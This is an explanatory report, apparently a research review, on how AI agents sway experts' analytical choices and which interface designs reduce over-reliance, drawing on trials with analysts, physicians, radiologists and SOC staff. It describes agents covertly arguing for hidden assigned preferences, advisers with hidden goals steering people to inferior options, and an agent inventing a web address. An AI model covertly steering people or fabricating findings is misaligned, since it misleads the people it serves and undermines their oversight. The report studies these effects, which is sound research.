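| Farms covered | Those that enrolled | The full membership |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count in proportion to production |

The data could not reveal a right answer to any of these. A farm that buys more fertiliser may produce more per hectare but less per dollar, and the board had not defined productivity. The effect on farms that chose to enrol may also differ from the effect on those that did not.

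Competent analysts can choose different methods because they disagree about which assumption is safer. Suppose average yields rise from 100 to 108 on enrolled farms and from 90 to 95 on the others. Difference-in-differences subtracts the second rise from the first and attributes the remaining 3 units to the service. It assumes that yields in both groups would have risen equally without the service. An adjusted comparison starts from the final gap of 13 units and removes the part that known differences, such as soil or farm size, can explain. It assumes that the data include every difference that matters.

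Each choice could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points, according to 新智元. An analyst could therefore get an estimate above or below the board's threshold without making a mistake.

### Measuring influence with a coin flip

For each participant, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour in each choice, and a fifth flip determined which final recommendation it would favour. The agent received these preferences in a hidden instruction, and the participants did not know about them. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article about the trial, the instruction also told the agent to stay honest, not to falsify data and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

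The task had no right answer, so the researchers could not count how often analysts followed wrong advice. They instead measured the flip rate, which is how much more often analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the rival. A prior preference for yield per hectare among most analysts would not distort the flip rate, because the coin flips that decided which option the agent favoured split those analysts evenly between the two groups.

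Let a be the share of analysts who choose option A when the agent favours A, and b the share who choose A when it favours B. If the groups are of equal size,

share who follow the agent = (a + 1 − b) / 2

flip rate = a − b = 2 × (share who follow the agent) − 1.

A following rate of 86% therefore corresponds to a flip rate of 72 percentage points, the figure Herdağdelen and colleagues report (p < 0.001). The split need not be symmetrical. If 95% chose A when the agent favoured it and 23% chose A when it didn't, both rates would be the same.

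The flip rate is the better measure of influence. If the agent never pushed anyone towards the option it opposed, the coin flips determined 72% of the choices. In the other 28%, the analysts would have chosen the same option either way. The agent happened to favour that option about half the time, so 14% of all choices count as following the agent although it didn't change them. 新智元 reported in its headline that AI controls 86% of top experts' key decisions, a figure that includes these coincidences.

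The effect is large enough that the small sample of 50 people doesn't matter much. Each person made four choices, for about 200 decisions in total. Even if each person's four decisions contained no more information than one, the 95% confidence interval for the flip rate would run from about 53 to 91 points.

### When the analyst had already taken a side

A high flip rate is less surprising if the analysts had not yet formed an opinion. KIberblick reports that on 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant took a position, and the researchers think many participants had not formed a view by then. On 39% of the decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

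Some participants did take a side, and the coin flip then determined whether the agent agreed with them. They switched 60% of the time when it disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed (p < 0.001), so about 7% must have switched even when it agreed. This comparison is the trial's best evidence that the agent changed participants' minds as well as supplying answers to those who had none.

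The 53-point figure is based on far fewer decisions than the main result, though. If participants took a side first on the remaining 23% of decisions, it covers about 46, split between agreement and disagreement. A rough 95% interval would then run from 30 to 76 points.

On the same assumption, the flip rate was 53 points when the participant spoke first and about 78 when the agent did. Stating a view first may have made people somewhat less likely to be swayed, but the researchers did not randomise who spoke first. People who volunteer an opinion probably hold it more firmly, and that alone may have made them harder to influence.

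Like any flip rate, these figures can't tell persuasion from acquiescence, and Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open which was more common.

### A small direct effect on the recommendation

The fifth coin flip had much less influence. The agent's preference for a rollout or for discontinuation shifted the final recommendation by 17 points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The p-value implies a 95% interval from about −1 to 35 points, so the direct effect may have been negligible or fairly large. The agent's preference also made participants 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, but this result is even less certain (p = 0.110).

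The analysts did not clearly keep control of the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's four assigned preferences on the earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

Both results can be true because the recommendation depends on the estimate, and the estimate depends on the four choices. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the estimated benefit starts at 3.5% and each choice adds or subtracts one point. Of the 16 possible combinations of choices, five give an estimate of 5.5% or more, five give 1.5% or less, and six give 3.5%, which is in the middle of the board's threshold.

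Suppose also that every analyst follows the agent on the four choices and applies the threshold when the estimate is clear. In the six borderline cases, half of the analysts adopt the agent's recommendation and half decide for themselves. The fifth coin flip then changes the analyst's recommendation in an average of three of the 16 cases, an effect of 19 points. Someone who knew only the first four coin flips would predict the ten clear cases correctly and guess half of the six borderline ones correctly, for an accuracy of 81%. If analysts mostly based their decisions on the numbers, we would expect a small direct effect and a strong prediction from the earlier choices.

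The analysts' own skills and opinions probably don't explain the 82%, because coin flips determined the preferences. But the figure leaves out anyone who recommended a compromise, such as the one-year pilot that 新智元 mentions, and the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance.

The result also depends heavily on the task. The data were synthetic, each analytical choice mattered a great deal and the threshold was narrow. Conclusions are often less sensitive to such choices. *Same Data, Divergent Results* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) summarises a project in which more than 450 researchers reanalysed the data behind 100 published papers in the social and behavioural sciences. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within a narrow margin of the original effect size, but 74% reached the same conclusion. When the answer is far from a threshold, an agent that makes the analytical choices will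 change the estimate more often than the decision.

### What the analysts wrote about their choices

After the task, participants explained their decisions. They remembered most of them accurately, but 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. About half (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. KIberblick adds that nobody suspected the agent's preferences had been assigned, and that participants who followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as the other participants.

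The answers don't establish subconscious manipulation, though Alex Imas of Google DeepMind, quoted by 新智元, called this a classic case of it. Someone asked to justify difference-in-differences will naturally talk about farms and trends, and may not think it relevant who first suggested the method. An analyst persuaded by a good argument would also repeat it. Some of the arguments are presumably standard in textbooks, so a few participants would have used them without help, but that can't easily explain the near-verbatim passages.

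The 52% is ambiguous too. Of the 50 participants, 26 rated the recommendation as more their own and 24 did not. Those 26 had spent an hour on the analysis and were responsible for the result, so they could reasonably call it theirs even if the agent supplied much of the reasoning.

The Transmitter describes a similar, older experiment in which people did deny the influence. Estate agents and undergraduates received property listings with manipulated prices. The listed price swayed the estate agents, who had seven to nine years' experience on average, as much as it swayed the undergraduates. The students admitted this, but most of the estate agents insisted they had relied on the property's features and their professional judgment.

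A manager who read the participants' explanations would have learned little about the agent's part in the analysis. Transcripts of the work can also mislead. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI classifier to attribute the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, and credited users with about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take. If a user types "use yield per hectare" after the agent has argued for it, a classifier could reasonably credit the user. Measuring the argument's effect requires a comparison with users whose agent argued for the other option.

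### Does it cost anything to defer?

Deferring may look harmless when both options are defensible. An analyst with no preference loses nothing by accepting a suggestion, and saves time deliberating. On this view, the participants were using their time sensibly, and a flip rate of 72 points is no cause for concern.

This argument is good for choices that make no difference, but these choices often decided whether the service continued. The client might also care how they were made. For example, weighting farms by production gives the largest farms the most influence over the result, which a cooperative of mostly small farms might not want. An analyst who accepted the agent's suggestion without thinking about it would not have known to ask the board.

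People also follow an adviser towards worse options. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and others in which 233 participants rated four options before and after consulting an AI adviser. The decisions were personal, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. One option was best by design. Some advisers had a hidden goal of promoting an inferior option, and raised the share of participants who preferred it by as much as 38 percentage points for decisions about money and 20 for emotional problems. Between 76% and 87% of participants still called these advisers helpful.

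That makes it less likely that people defer only when nothing is at stake. But the advisers in that experiment were trying to mislead people, whereas the agent in Anthropic's trial was told to concede if the data clearly contradicted it. Neither experiment shows how often experts would accept a worse method if an honest agent recommended it.

### Would other analysts defer as much?

The participants knew the statistical methods but were new to the subject. Nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis, according to KIberblick. Someone who had worked for the cooperative for ten years would probably have firm views on how to measure productivity, and might have settled on an answer before the agent gave one.

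IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, states that research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. This is weak evidence that these factors make no difference, because the trial was too small to detect moderate effects. Comparing the more experienced half of the participants with the less experienced half would reliably detect only a gap in flip rates of about 27 percentage points, or a larger one if each person's decisions were correlated. The trial could therefore have missed a difference between a flip rate of 60% among veterans and 84% among beginners. The estate agents were swayed despite experience in their own field, but valuing a house is a different task from designing an analysis.

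The timing of the registration is a smaller problem. Researchers register their plans before a trial so that they can't choose the most flattering analysis afterwards, but Herdağdelen and colleagues registered theirs after the first 17 participants had begun. Even if all 17 were among the 50 who used the agent and followed it on every choice, the other 33 would still have followed it 79% of the time, for a flip rate of about 58 points. Late registration can't explain the main result. It matters more for the borderline result on the recommendation, where a different analysis could move the p-value across the usual cut-off of 0.05.

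### An agent without instructions

The most serious limitation is that the researchers told the agent to favour one side. KIberblick quotes them as saying that it influenced people by "making the case for only one option", and reports that it rarely explained why a competent specialist might choose the other. An agent that listed the advantages of both options might have had much less influence. The flip rate of 72 points therefore applies to an agent that argues honestly for an assigned side, and may be too high for an assistant with no assigned preference.

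However, agents favour some options even without instructions. When the researchers ran the agent with none, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. That figure doesn't measure how strongly the agent would argue for those options with a person, so it can't replace a flip rate for ordinary use. The influence could even be greater in ordinary use, because an agent may pick a weighting and write the code without the analyst ever learning that there was a choice.

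An agent's preferences may also depend on the topic. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), agents analysed identical numbers presented as evidence about different questions. They answered "yes" most often when that matched beliefs they had stated beforehand, least often when it contradicted them, and at a rate in between when the presentation was neutral. This held in all three subject areas studied. Some of this is reasonable, since surprising claims should require more evidence. But an analyst who accepts such an agent's reading of the data also accepts its prior beliefs, which the agent may never have mentioned.

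### Many teams and one model

An analyst who defers to an agent replaces one defensible judgment with another. If many analysts defer to the same agent, they also lose the disagreement that would have shown how much the answer depends on judgment.

Human analysts disagree a lot. Pörtner's *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* reports a study in which 146 research teams estimated the same causal effect. Their central estimates were broadly similar, but the variation between teams was often about as large as the sampling uncertainty, the only kind an ordinary confidence interval includes. Readers can notice this extra uncertainty only if they see several independent analyses.

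The trial's figures give a rough idea of how much disagreement might disappear. If analysts without AI split evenly and independently on the four choices, two of them would agree on all four about 6% of the time (1 in 16). If both used an agent that favoured the same options, and each followed it on 86% of choices, that would rise to about 33%. Real analysts don't split evenly, so they would agree more often without AI and the increase would be smaller. Still, a reader could easily mistake the agreement for independent confirmation. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of this kind of false consensus, including in reviews of AI safety, where the model assisting reviewers may influence several supposedly separate judgments.

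Telling agents to hold different opinions may not restore the variety. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) gave two AI coding agents a dataset that human teams had already used to study whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Prior beliefs were a major reason the human teams' estimates differed. When the researchers gave the agents an anti-immigration belief, their average estimates barely moved, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. The agents changed some analytical decisions, but in different directions from people with the same belief. A model whose estimates respond this little to an assigned belief is harder to bias on purpose, but a team that wants a second opinion may have to assign specific methods, as the coin flips did, or use a different model.

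### Fewer serious flaws with the agent

The trial also included 11 other analysts who did the task without AI. IT之家 reports that 55% of their analyses (six of 11) had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% (three of 50) of the analyses done with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it.

A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the agent may not have caused all of it. The coin flips determined what the agent favoured, not who used one. According to 新智元, the 11 analysts chose to work without AI. People who turn down an AI agent may be less familiar with current tools or less careful, and might have made more mistakes even with the agent. Or they might be unusually skilled, in which case the comparison understates the benefit. With only 11 people, the 55% is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 23% to 83%.

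Evidence from people who all had an agent is less encouraging. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals took the same data-science hiring test with the same tool. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often left parts unfinished so that they could break the problem down and examine the agent's output. This comparison isn't randomised either, since participants chose how much to delegate. Both findings can be true, because an agent can prevent many coding mistakes overall even if the people who rely on it most overlook the ones it makes.

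Checking for mistakes would not have revealed the agent's influence on the farm analyses. A reviewer looking for serious flaws would have passed 47 of the 50, even though coin flips had decided most of the choices in them. Before putting his name on an analysis, Turner checks whether he can explain why its choices suit the question and how the conclusions might change with different choices.

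## Which changes to the way AI advice is shown reduce over-reliance?

In Anthropic's trial, the agent usually stated its preference first and argued for only one side. A company can change both, and researchers have tested several other ways of presenting AI advice. Some make people follow wrong advice less often, but may also make them reject more of the right advice or take longer. None of the experiments below tested these changes on security analysts.

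### Deciding before seeing the verdict

People who form their own answer first have something to compare the AI's answer with. Asking for that answer is an example of what psychologists call a cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes people stop and think. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that delayed the AI's suggestion or asked participants for their own answer before showing it. The 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI named the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions.

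| Choosing the ingredient | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points (p = 0.003), but people without AI still did far better on the questions the AI got wrong. On the full decision, which included choosing the best replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

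Overall accuracy hardly changed, apparently because forcing also made people reject good suggestions. Judging from the averages in the table, when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time without forcing and 67% with it. Forcing therefore raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 points on the rest. If the AI had been wrong only 5% of the time, the same changes would have lowered overall accuracy by nearly 4 points. The 5-point loss is a rough estimate, but even a small loss matters when an agent is usually right.

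Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people who don't enjoy demanding thinking. Similarly, Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing significantly helped with the full decision only for participants who enjoy such thinking.

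In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 American physicians an hour to diagnose up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group of 27 saw the AI's analysis first. The other 43 wrote their own diagnoses, then read the AI's analysis and could revise their answers.

Physicians scored 75% on average before seeing any AI analysis, 82% when they saw it after making their own assessment, and 85% when they saw it first. The 3-point gap was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). But physicians who saw the AI analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (p = 0.026). Physicians who made their own assessment first took about a minute longer per case, though this difference was significant only after the researchers excluded six physicians who had not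 followed the instructions.

This trial was a poor test of over-reliance because the researchers planted no wrong advice and the AI alone scored 87%, so relying on it would usually help. Even so, after physicians read the AI's second opinion, their scores for diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases and rose in 52. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) also compared AI advice given after physicians had made their own diagnosis with advice given while they were making it. Accuracy rose substantially in both, but physicians sometimes replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one from the AI.

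Asking people to decide first can also bias the AI's answer. The physicians in the second group pasted their answers into the AI, which had instructions to disregard them. In a sample of 29 of these cases, the AI's own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 14 times. When the AI went first, this happened once in 29 cases. A company can avoid the problem by having the agent finish its analysis before it receives the analyst's answer. Microsoft's phishing agent already works in this order, since it starts when an employee reports an email.

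### Explanations that are quick to check

An explanation can help people notice a bad verdict, but it can also make the verdict more convincing. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and others in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh effort against reward when they choose whether to do a task themselves, check the AI's explanation or copy its answer. Copying takes no effort, so if checking is as much work as the task, many people will copy. Checking was roughly that much work in earlier experiments that found no benefit from explanations. For example, reading an AI's explanation of a reading-comprehension answer takes about as much effort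 as reading the passage.

Researchers tested whether explanations reduce over-reliance by asking 731 people to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations made no difference on easy mazes, but on harder ones, people who saw them followed the AI's wrong answers less often than people who saw only the answer. The benefit was larger when the explanation was easier to follow. Paying more for correct answers also reduced over-reliance.

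Whether it is worth checking an agent's verdicts in a SOC depends partly on how long each check takes. As a rough example, suppose an agent is wrong on 5% of emails, a check catches half of its errors and an analyst's time costs $60 an hour. A two-minute check costs $2 and catches an average of one error per 40 emails checked, so checking saves money only if catching an error saves more than $80. If a better explanation cuts the check to 20 seconds, that threshold drops to about $13.

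An analyst can quickly check an explanation that shows where a fake DocuSign link leads, but has to reread the whole email if the explanation is only that the message looks suspicious.

Quick checks are less useful for "not malicious" verdicts. If an AI draws a route through a maze, anyone can see whether it reaches the exit. But an agent can give several true reasons for clearing an email and still miss the one detail that makes it an attack, and checking those reasons would not reveal the omission.

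False reassurance also misleads language models. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models false notes about code the models were auditing. Notes claiming that a missing safety check was present reduced the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models often looked for the check and found it. Instructions in the prompt did not reliably help, but verifying each note separately and showing the model which ones were false recovered 12 points for one model. A company could check its agent's explanations in the same way before analysts see them, but Liu and Gao did not test the effect on human readers.

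### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan.

| AI output | AI's first diagnosis right | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
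|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points, not significant | 25–31% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% | 2.5 points, not significant | 63–80% |

(The ranges cover wrong diagnoses with correct explanations and with incorrect ones.)

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the reasoning helped these radiologists recognise errors, but they followed wrong diagnoses about as often as radiologists who received little or no explanation. Much of their advantage seems to come from the AI giving them the right diagnosis more often and from their accepting it more readily. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for the AI's accuracy, but the advantage was no longer significant on the cases where the AI was consistently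 right or consistently wrong in all three formats.

### Choosing which reasons to show

Showing people only part of an explanation can work better than showing all of it. In the first experiment by Li and colleagues, showing participants GPT-4's analysis of a recommendation did not significantly change their accuracy or reliance, whether the analysis appeared all at once or piece by piece. The researchers then built an adaptive version that chose which pieces to show.

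The adaptive system first estimated the best answer by combining the recommendation with a forecast of what a person would decide alone. It then selected the pieces of analysis most likely to move the participant towards that answer, based on how earlier participants had reacted. It stopped when further pieces were unlikely to help.

In a second experiment, with 844 participants, the adaptive version significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing the recommendation alone, both for predicting incomes (p = 0.028) and reoffending (p = 0.002). It did not significantly increase under-reliance. Participants also read fewer pieces per case, about three instead of five for incomes. In a further experiment, everyone saw the same number of pieces and the adaptive version still led to more accurate decisions, so the choice of pieces mattered.

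The participants may not have become better at judging advice, because the system identified doubtful recommendations and selected pieces that opposed them. Of the pieces participants saw, 51% supported the recommendation about income when it was right, but only 21% did when it was wrong. A company that can do this for phishing could also correct the agent's verdict, or give the doubtful emails to an analyst without showing a verdict. Li and colleagues warn that someone could use the same technique to steer people towards a harmful decision.

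### Showing accuracy and confidence

People can use an agent's average accuracy to decide how much to trust it in general, but not to decide which verdicts to doubt. A confidence score for each verdict can help with the second decision. *First Impressions* (2026) cites one experiment in which a model's stated accuracy affected lay people's trust, and another in which confidence scores helped people match their trust to the model's reliability when estimating house prices.

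Bono told all the analysts who saw the agent's verdicts how accurate it was, so his trial cannot show whether that information helped. But we can use his figures to estimate how much confidence scores could help. About 5% of the emails that the agent cleared were attacks. Suppose the agent gave accurate confidence scores for 100 cleared emails, 99% for 71 of them and 85% for the other 29. Those 29 would contain more than four of the five attacks, so an analyst could find most of the agent's misses by reading fewer than a third of the cleared emails.

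Confidence scores should also change how much evidence an analyst needs to overrule the agent. Under Bono's four-to-one scoring, if the agent is 99% sure an email is harmless, the analyst needs evidence that is about 25 times as common in attacks as in harmless emails. If the agent is 85% sure, the ratio need only be 1.4. An analyst who knew only that the agent's "harmless" verdicts are wrong 5% of the time on average would use a ratio of 4.75 for every email, which is too low when the agent is 99% sure and too high when it is 85% sure.

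In the Chinese pathology trial, re-examining the 37% of cases where the AI was least confident would have covered all of its errors. But confidence scores can mislead analysts. If an agent reports 99% confidence that a well-disguised malicious email is harmless, the score will draw analysts away from the email that most needs their attention.

### Presenting more than one option

An agent could also describe several options instead of recommending one. But radiologists who received five possible diagnoses followed the first one in 63% to 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five seems complete, so people stop looking for other possibilities.

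The comparison with the other formats is uneven because the AI's first diagnosis was wrong on seven cases in the list format and only four or five in the others. Some radiologists would also have made the same mistakes without the AI. But Xu and colleagues similarly found that people given two answers fixed on the first and discounted the second.

Some decisions have several reasonable answers, as in Anthropic's farm analysis. In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that sets out alternative treatments, the conditions for each and what to do if those conditions aren't met. They asked 250 physicians to write treatment strategies and scored how fully these covered an expert panel's requirements. The physicians averaged 66 out of 100 with the agent, 61 with a search tool that used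 the same knowledge base and 53 without help.

The gain was largest for listing possible treatments and their conditions, which the agent itself supplies. Physicians wrote down more alternatives, but the score doesn't show whether the agent's preferred treatment swayed them less than a single recommendation would have. Researchers could test this by randomising which option an agent presents first and measuring the flip rate.

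For data analysis, it may help to show the choices behind a result. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which splitting an AI's analysis into editable steps and assumptions made it easier for people to verify and direct the work. An editable line such as "count every farm equally" at least shows the analyst that equal weighting was a choice.

### Seeded errors in daily work

The wrong verdicts that researchers plant to measure over-reliance could also help to prevent it. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags, then tell the screeners what they missed. A SOC could add defused phishing emails with false "not malicious" verdicts to the queue and reveal each one after the analyst has decided.

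The evidence that planting fake attacks would keep people alert when they review AI verdicts is indirect. In Sawyer and Hancock's email experiment, people were more likely to miss an attack when attacks were rarer, so adding fake ones might improve detection. However, the participants had no AI verdicts. Even if analysts caught more planted attacks, they might not catch more real ones, because the planted emails may have recognisable features or analysts may learn to look only for the kinds of attack the company plants.

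The extra review time depends on how common attacks have to be. Of the 882 cleared emails in the earlier example, 24 were attacks, or 2.7%. Adding 21 fake attacks would raise the share to 5% and add about 40 minutes of review at the pace of Bono's trial. Raising it to 20%, as in Bono's queues, would take about 190 fake attacks and around six hours. Analysts might also conclude that the agent makes more mistakes than it does and start overruling its correct verdicts. Telling them how many errors are planted would reduce that risk.

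Seeded errors are useful only where people review the verdicts, not where the agent closes harmless cases automatically.

### Counting the same evidence twice

An analyst who thinks carefully about AI advice can still misuse it by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose 12% of reported emails are malicious, and a link to an unrelated domain is five times as common in malicious emails as in harmless ones. An email with such a link then has a 41% chance of being malicious. If the agent flags the email only because of that link, its verdict adds no new evidence. But an analyst who treats the verdict as separate evidence of the same strength will put the chance at 77%.

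Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, use it to explain how informative advice can make decisions worse. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, develop the model further, for a choice between two equally likely answers. Let h be the strength of the person's evidence, a the strength of the AI's, and s the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The person's accuracy alone is

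Φ(√(h/2)),

where Φ(x) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of x. If the person trusts the AI fully and treats all of its evidence as new, their accuracy with the AI is

Φ((h + a) / √(2 × (h + a + 2as))).

The overlap s appears only in the bottom of the fraction. Shared evidence that happens to be misleading counts twice, so more overlap always lowers accuracy. With h = 1, the person is right 76.0% of the time alone. Values for a of 0.1, 0.3 and 1 give the following results:

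| AI's accuracy alone | Person with AI, 90% of its evidence shared | Person with AI, none shared |
|---|---|---|
| 59% | 75.4% | 77.1% |
| 65% | 75.1% | 79.0% |
| 76% | 76.6% | 84.1% |

When the AI and the person share most of their evidence, improving the AI's accuracy from 59% to 65% makes the person slightly less accurate, because the person counts more evidence twice. A stronger AI can add enough new evidence to make up for this. The harm in the example is less than one percentage point, but the benefit lost to shared evidence is much larger. A 65%-accurate AI with entirely new evidence helps more than a 76%-accurate AI that mostly repeats what the person knows.

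Kong and colleagues compared the model with data from 315 online workers who answered exam questions before and after seeing an AI's response. Accuracy rose from 61% to 82%, and the data ruled out the possibility that workers completely ignored the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. The workers' main mistake was trusting the AI too little, and they gave its evidence only about a quarter of the ideal weight. At that level of trust, people who completely ignored the overlap would be less accurate than they are alone only if it exceeded about 86% of the AI's evidence. The estimated overlap was 7% for one AI and 13% for the other. Asking workers to answer first may also have made them less willing to accept the AI's answer.

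The agent's and the analyst's evidence probably overlaps much more in phishing triage, because both examine the same message, links and attachments. Analysts could therefore make the same mistake as the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues, who treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence.

New evidence would be more useful than a second look at the same email. An analyst could ask the employee whether they were expecting a contract to sign, or call a supplier on a known number to confirm a change of bank details. A phone call takes longer than opening a link, so it makes most sense when the agent is unsure or a mistake would do serious harm. Developers can also train agents to find what analysts tend to miss, so that the two are less likely to miss the same things.

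### Who took part in the tests

| Change | Tests on working professionals | Tests on lay participants |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding first | Physicians, with no planted errors (Everett and colleagues) | Meal choices (Buçinca and colleagues) |
| Explanations | Radiologists (Spitzer and colleagues) and other clinicians (Jabbour and others) | Mazes (Vasconcelos and colleagues) |
| Adaptive choice of reasons | None described here | Income and reoffending (Li and colleagues) |
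| Accuracy or confidence | None with a comparison group | Trust in predictions, including house prices |
| Several options | Radiologists (Spitzer and colleagues) and lung cancer physicians (Wang and colleagues) | Two suggested answers (Xu and colleagues) |
| Routine seeded errors | Used in airport screening, not tested with AI verdicts | None described here |
| Evidence the AI lacks | None described here | Model fitted to exam answers, no test of adding evidence (Kong and colleagues) |

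The clearest reductions in over-reliance come from trials in which lay participants chose ingredients, solved mazes, or predicted incomes or reoffending. Among working professionals, the best-tested changes are when the AI's advice appears and how its explanations are formatted. Physicians did at least as well when they saw the AI's analysis first as when they saw it later. Step-by-step explanations made radiologists more accurate but did not clearly make them better at rejecting wrong diagnoses.

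## Do the trial results hold in daily work?

Most of the trials so far gave people an AI for a few hours at most, and Bono's analysts finished their 25 emails in under an hour. An analyst who uses an agent every day may check its work less after weeks of seeing it get things right, or when tired late in a shift. But a missed attack at work can seriously harm the employer, while the worst that could happen in Bono's trial was a smaller payment, so analysts may check more carefully at work. Short trials could therefore either understate or overstate over-reliance in daily work.

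Analysts in daily work also get incomplete feedback on the agent, because often nobody finds out when it clears an attack and the analyst agrees. In the earlier example, 24 of 882 cleared emails were attacks, and analysts who saw the agent's verdicts would catch about 13 of them. If they never heard about the other 11, they would think the agent made about half as many of these mistakes as it does.

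### Four months with an agent in a university SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* reports 14 months of fieldwork in the SOC of a large university. Two doctoral students worked there as first-tier analysts and built an AI agent, the Companion, to help with the work. It looks up the addresses and devices in an alert, then drafts a report with a verdict and a recommended action. Other analysts could use it on real alerts in the last four months of the fieldwork. Six did, on 108 tickets (the SOC's records of individual alerts), and three of the six accounted for 100 of those tickets.

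The analysts reused some or all of the agent's text in 98 of their closing reports (91%). Like a high agreement rate, this could result from either good checking or rubber-stamping.

Analysts kept the agent's verdict on 67% of tickets and its recommendation on 69%, so they did not approve everything it wrote. But almost all of their changes went in the same direction.

| Agent's verdict | Tickets | Analyst kept it | Analyst made it more serious | Analyst made it less serious |
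|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 | – |
| Uncertain | 40 | 12 | 2 | 26 |
| Malicious | 30 | 22 | – | 8 |

(Some of these counts follow from the published totals.)

Analysts in the field study accepted all 38 "benign" verdicts. These may all have been correct, but Bono's analysts missed nearly half of the agent's wrong "benign" verdicts, and the field study had no separate check that would have revealed such errors. The researchers acknowledge that the analysts were not independent judges of accuracy, because the agent's reasoning had influenced them. They suggest hiring other analysts to redo some of the tickets.

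Analysts seem to have based many of the downgrades on local knowledge. Of the 26 "uncertain" alerts that they closed as benign, 15 involved the same sign of a Cloudflare tunnel, a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. Students at the university often set up these tunnels, but the agent did not have this information. The analysts were probably right in most of these cases, though an attacker could use the same service.

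There are some signs that analysts checked the agent's work. They added their own screenshots to 51 reports. One analyst asked where a suspicious web address had come from and discovered that the agent had invented it. The researchers take this as evidence of vigilance, but one case is not enough to estimate how often analysts would catch invented details. On 91 of the 108 tickets, the analyst sent the agent no messages after the opening request.

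Analysts used the agent on 1.4% of the SOC's tickets in the first four weeks and 48% in the last four. In between, the researchers had made it attach screenshots of the pages it consulted, and they credit the rise mainly to analysts being able to verify its findings at a glance. That is plausible, since the language model could invent text but not a screenshot. However, the screenshots also saved analysts work, whether or not they looked at them, because analysts already routinely put screenshots in their reports.

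Near the end of the study, one of the heaviest users said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." Managers at the security operations centre (SOC) had let only experienced analysts use the agent, to reduce the risk of missed errors, and the SOC had not officially adopted it. The researchers expect that this made the analysts more cautious. Beginners using an approved product might check its output less.

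### Time saved, by the analysts' own estimates

The researchers estimate that the agent saved its three heaviest users 30% to 50% of their time per ticket. They measured how long tickets took with the agent, but their figures for work without it came only from what the analysts told them beforehand.

| Analyst | Median minutes with the agent | Analyst's estimate without it |
|---|---|---|
| A2 | 9.9 | 10 to 20 |
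| A3 | 7.6 | About 15, or up to 60 for a novel alert |
| A5 | 20.6 | 8 if routine, 20 to 30 if complex |

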